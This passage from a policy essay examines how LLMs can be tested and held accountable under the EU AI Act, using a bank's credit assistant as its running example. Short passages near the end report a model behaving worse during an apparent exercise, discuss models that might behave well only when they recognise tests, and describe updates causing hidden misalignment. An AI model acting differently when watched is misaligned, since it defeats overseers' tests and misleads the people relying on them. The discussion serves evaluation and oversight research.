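| Test | 300 old loan files | Whether the old files resemble future ones |
| Decision | Approve, restrict or reject the assistant | What to do if the result is close to the limit |

Two careful banks could answer these questions differently. A bank that counts omissions as errors will report a higher error rate than one that counts only wrong figures, even if both use the same model.

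Chaturvedi and colleagues illustrate the threshold step with a model's answer to a clinical question. A medical guideline supports three of the answer's four claims, so the answer scores 0.75. The software flags it and sends it to a reviewer because the threshold is 0.85, but the same answer would have passed with a threshold of 0.70.

The score is also crude. At a threshold of 0.85, an answer with four claims passes only if the guideline supports all of them, because one unsupported claim lowers the score to 0.75. An answer with 20 claims could include three unsupported ones and still pass. Because every claim has equal weight, a credit memo with 19 correct details and the wrong income would score 0.95.

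Chaturvedi and colleagues would set the threshold separately for each use, by testing it on human-labelled examples and weighing false alarms against missed errors. They want someone to be accountable for the decision and the reasons to be recorded. That is sensible, but a false alarm takes a few minutes of a bank officer's time, while a missed error can lose an applicant a loan. As with review times, a bank that considers only the consequences for itself will tend to choose a threshold that flags too little.

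Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system chooses the limit first, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A supervisor can object later and a court makes the final decision, but the applicant has no say. It would be better if the bank proposed a limit with its reasons, and the supervisor could reject it before the bank used the system on anyone.

### Attempts to turn rules into tests

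In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the whole AI Act into tests for language models. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, derived technical requirements from the articles related to each principle, and looked for benchmarks that could measure them.

| Duty in the Act | What COMPL-AI measures | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
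| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Whether the model reproduces text from copyrighted books | Whether the provider has a policy and follows it |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Whether the model denies being human in 74 invented scenarios | Whether the product's screen tells them |
| Let deployers interpret the output | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | Why the model gave that answer |
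| Be robust | How scores change when questions contain spelling errors, dialect or new wording | How the customer's complete system performs |

In each row, the benchmark measures something researchers already know how to test that is close to the duty. In the third row, for example, it measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. If a model is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 should be correct. A credit officer would find this measure useful, but it would not explain where a wrong income figure came from.

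Some duties have no test. COMPL-AI found no adequate way to measure how well an LLM's outputs can be explained, or how easily someone can correct or reverse their effects. It derived no technical requirement for the model from the principle of human oversight, because that principle concerns how people use the system. The preamble to the EU AI Act mentions accountability as a seventh principle, but the Act does not define it and COMPL-AI leaves it out. TrustLLM has no test for accountability either.

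Guldimann and colleagues ran their suite on 12 models. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all 12 did poorly on fairness. The survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that the suite had about 27 benchmarks and that none of the models fully complied with the Act. But a low score does not establish a breach, because the Act sets no pass mark for these benchmarks, and Guldimann and colleagues warn that their results have no legal force. The suite also tests only the model, while many of the Act's duties apply to a complete high-risk system.

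*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) starts from lists of harms rather than from principles. Its researchers took 314 risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, grouped them into 45 broader categories, and checked three existing safety benchmarks against those categories. Twenty-one of the categories appeared in only one benchmark or in none. The new benchmark fills many of these gaps, but two-thirds of its sources are company policies, so a model can fail an item without anyone having broken a law.

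A later critique, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), credits AIR-Bench with making clear whose rules define harm, but objects that each test is a single exchange with an isolated model and that the benchmark offers no way to convert a score into a risk in use. One remedy it suggests is a safety multiplier, similar to an engineer's safety margin. For instance, a bank that could tolerate errors in 1 per cent of real memos might allow no more than 0.2 per cent in tests, though the factor of five would still need to be justified.

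Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction in *Bench-2-CoP*, starting with 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and identifying which of the capabilities and tendencies in the EU's Code of Practice each question tests. They used an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the questions after comparing it with human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

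| Systemic risk | Questions with some connection to it | Questions on the most directly relevant capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88%) | 642 on persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 (1.7%) | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 (0.8%) | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

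The high figure for manipulation comes mostly from questions labelled as tests of hallucination. Most of those are exam questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, where any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. The loss-of-control figure is also overstated. Of its 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment, and these are mostly philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories.

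The study has its own weaknesses. A sample of 597 questions would be expected to contain about 0.1 questions on cyberattacks, so it cannot show how well the LLM recognised such rare items. More importantly, the six benchmarks leave out specialised tests such as SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used and which appears in the team's own survey of industry practice. The results support the team's conclusion that public benchmarks alone are insufficient to show compliance, but they do not show that companies fail to test for these dangers privately.

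Assessing an organisation's procedures instead of testing its model still requires judgement. *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026) presents an LLM-based auditor with 30 controls taken largely from NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor rated three fictional organisations on each control from 0 to 5, and the highest overall score was 71 per cent, for a bank. Two people independently assessed all 90 ratings and agreed with each other on 65 of them (72.2 per cent). If two assessors with the same documents disagree that often, a bank's compliance score depends partly on who does the scoring.

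### The state of the EU's standards

Harmonised standards should remove some of this uncertainty. The European Commission describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. But Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements a standard covers (European Union, 2024).

So far, one harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems has taken effect. Digital Policy Alert lists it as EN 18286, in effect since 14 October 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, describes the delays. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards for these systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

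EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A bank that follows it would have a procedure for testing its credit assistant, but the standard does not limit how many income figures the assistant may get wrong. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models.

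To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain AI standards could skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. They would then deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies would get standards sooner, but a flaw that someone spotted in the draft on human oversight might still be published.

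The people who write these standards will make some of the judgements that legislators left open. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and the European Commission (2025) said in a letter that it is not responsible for what they produce and can only decide whether to endorse the finished standards. A complainant told the European Ombudsman that the AI committee's membership and the interests behind it were not public, and alleged that large technology companies dominated the committee. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, noting that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but stressed the need for transparency. The Ombudsman repeated this call in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

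Even a complete set of standards may not include the limit the bank needs for wrong income figures in credit memos, because a standard that covers every kind of high-risk system can hardly be that specific. It could prescribe how a provider should choose and justify a limit, which would at least give a supervisor something to examine.

### What a clean test leaves open

As calculated earlier, if the tests are independent, 300 memos without an error put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 100,000 memos would produce about 1,000 errors. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 1,000.

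The upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n after n tests without an error. To bring it down to 0.1 per cent, the bank would need about 3,000 memos without an error, and for 0.01 per cent about 30,000. Checking that many memos is feasible for income figures, which software can compare with a payslip. It is much harder for errors that only an expert can recognise.

Independent test cases are also hard to obtain. If the 300 payslips came from 30 employers, each with one layout, and the model could read either all or none of the payslips in a given layout, the bank would in effect have run only 30 tests. The upper bound would then be about 10 per cent of layouts. The bound for self-employed applicants would also be about 10 per cent if only 30 of the files were theirs.

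If officers start using the assistant for mortgages, or the bank opens branches in a country with different payslips, the 300 memos provide little evidence about the new, untested use.

Even if a model is retested after every update, each result applies only to the version tested. Bakman and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, shows that a model can pass every possible test of its outputs and still become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking training update.

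A toy model shows how different weights can produce identical outputs. It has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x, where x is the input. In version 1, both weights are 0. In version 2, a is 0 and b is 10. Both versions output 0 for every input, so a tester who sees only outputs cannot tell them apart.

A developer trains each version on one example, with input 1 and correct answer 1. A standard training step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 × b to a, and 0.1 × a to b. Version A does not change, but in version B, a rises to 1, and the model now outputs 10 when the input is 1. The two versions had different weights before training, but the difference affected their outputs only afterward.

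This type of result shows that an update can cause such changes. A bank cannot infer from it how often real updates do so, and most updates probably do not. But because such changes are possible, no number of tests on the old version's outputs can certify the new version. An assessor who can examine the weights might do better, although nobody can yet reliably predict a model's future behaviour from them.

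**Models that recognise tests.** A larger sample helps only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In Anthropic's rerun of Claude Mythos 5's break-in, the model behaved worse when the target looked like part of an exercise. The reverse would be worse for a regulator, because a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass 30,000 tests and still misbehave in use. This is a serious problem for tests of deception or sabotage, but probably a minor one for payslips, because a model that misreads them in use is likely to misread them in tests too.

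### The evidence on accountability mechanisms

Benchmarks leave out most of the duties that fall on institutions. To find out what researchers know about those duties, Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases on 31 March 2026. They looked for peer-reviewed papers since 2022 that combined terms for language models, for accountability or related ideas, and for a field such as healthcare, finance or law. The search returned 4,512 records, or 3,825 without duplicates. Four rounds of screening led to a final set of 122 studies, including nine that the team found by following citations.

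The review identifies four gaps in this literature:

- Papers call for human oversight without specifying how it should work.
- Researchers have no shared measures of accountability.
- Technical and governance researchers work largely apart.
- Few studies test whether the mechanisms work, for example whether an incident leads an organisation to make lasting changes.

The make-up of the sample supports the last point. Only 28 of the 122 papers are empirical case studies, while 39 are conceptual papers or surveys. The third point is harder to assess from this sample, because the search included only papers that named a field of application and so missed more general work on accountability.

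In their review, Chaturvedi and colleagues find that mechanisms become less mature the further they are from the model, while legal duties become more specific. They describe these trends as two crossing curves, with the greatest risk where they meet. They regard the duties on human oversight and post-release monitoring as the most specific, and note that researchers have evaluated oversight mostly in simulations.

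The review contains no measurements from which to draw these curves. It bases its maturity ratings on "three signal counts" that it never defines, and it has no scale for how specific a duty is. Its ratings also do not follow the pattern very well.

| Layer, from nearest the model to furthest away | The review's maturity ratings |
|---|---|
| The model and its origins | High for model cards and datasheets; emerging for watermarks in generated text |
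| The application | High for retrieval and logging; medium for filters and uncertainty estimates; emerging for records of how each output arose |
| Human oversight | Medium |
| Governance and redress | Medium |

The two layers furthest from the model have the same rating, and the two nearest have the lowest ratings. The claim about legal duties is also doubtful, because Article 14 sets no minimum review time, while Annex IV lists in some detail what a system's technical documentation must contain. A more modest conclusion is sound, which is that the AI Act will rely on human oversight from December 2027 and there is little evidence from real workplaces about how well such oversight works.

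Chaturvedi and colleagues turn their findings into a framework, LAAF, with indicators for each layer, but they do not claim to have shown that it works. The indicators include how often reviewers override an output and what share of incidents the organisation closes. These measures need as much interpretation as any benchmark. A bank's override rate might rise because reviewers became more careful or because the model got worse, and the bank can close an incident without fixing its cause.

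The researchers also describe a case they could not diagnose with their framework, in which every record is in order but the person affected objects to the rule behind the decision. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who earns less than €2,500 a month. Even if it logs every refusal and reads every payslip correctly, a part-time worker with low expenses might still have a good argument that the rule is unfair, and an accuracy test cannot settle that argument.

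### Deciding without complete tests

The strongest reply to the problems above is that AI companies and deployers can prepare safety cases, release systems in stages and keep monitoring them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain requires one from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil installations. Regulators in these industries also have to decide without complete tests, since nobody can try out every way a nuclear plant might fail.

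A safety case for the credit assistant might have four main claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely misstates income | 3,000 checked memos without an error | An update, or a new type of document |
| Officers catch many of the remaining errors | Results from planted errors | Shorter reviews |
| The bank would notice an increase in errors | Thorough checks of a random sample each week | Checkers who miss errors themselves |
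| Applicants can get mistakes corrected | Letters that state the income used, and records of reviews | Applicants who do not reply |

The argument has an advantage over a test score because it connects several kinds of evidence and exposes its assumptions. A supervisor who doubts the second claim can check whether the conclusion holds without it. Anthropic's risk reports are similar arguments, and METR's reviews of them show that a good critic can accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning.

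Releasing the model in stages produces evidence that no test on old files can provide. The bank could begin by having the model draft memos that no officer uses, then give it to a few officers, and expand its use only if the error rate stays below the limit. But the first real applicants bear more of the risk, so the bank should check their memos more thoroughly and tell them how to contest a refusal.

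Monitoring needs a rule for when to act. Chaturvedi and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance for measures such as override rates and failed searches, so that a breach automatically goes to a reviewer. Suppose the bank produces 300 memos a day, thoroughly checks a random 30, and pauses the assistant if it finds five or more faulty memos in a five-day week. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 2 per cent of weeks. If an update raises the rate to 4 per cent, the bank has about a 72 per cent chance of noticing in the first week, but a full week at that rate would produce about 60 faulty memos. Monitoring limits the damage, but the bank would still have to find those memos and reconsider the applications.

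Frequent updates also require a plan for managing changes. Chaturvedi and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration's change-control plans for medical AI, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. A bank could ask its LLM provider for a similar plan, but the provider would have to agree.

Safety cases can fail badly when nobody challenges them. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI company that has already announced a release date, or a bank that has already counted the savings, could easily make the same assumption about a language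 model.

To use this method, the bank therefore needs someone outside the lending team to look for reasons why the case is wrong, a limit that managers cannot relax after seeing the results, and a way to return to manual work at short notice. The supervisor needs staff who can understand the argument, access to the evidence behind it, and the power to reject it. The AI Act is weak on this last point for credit systems, because it lets their providers assess their own compliance before use. If the bank built the assistant, it would both write the argument and decide whether to accept it, and the supervisor might not read it until an applicant had complained.
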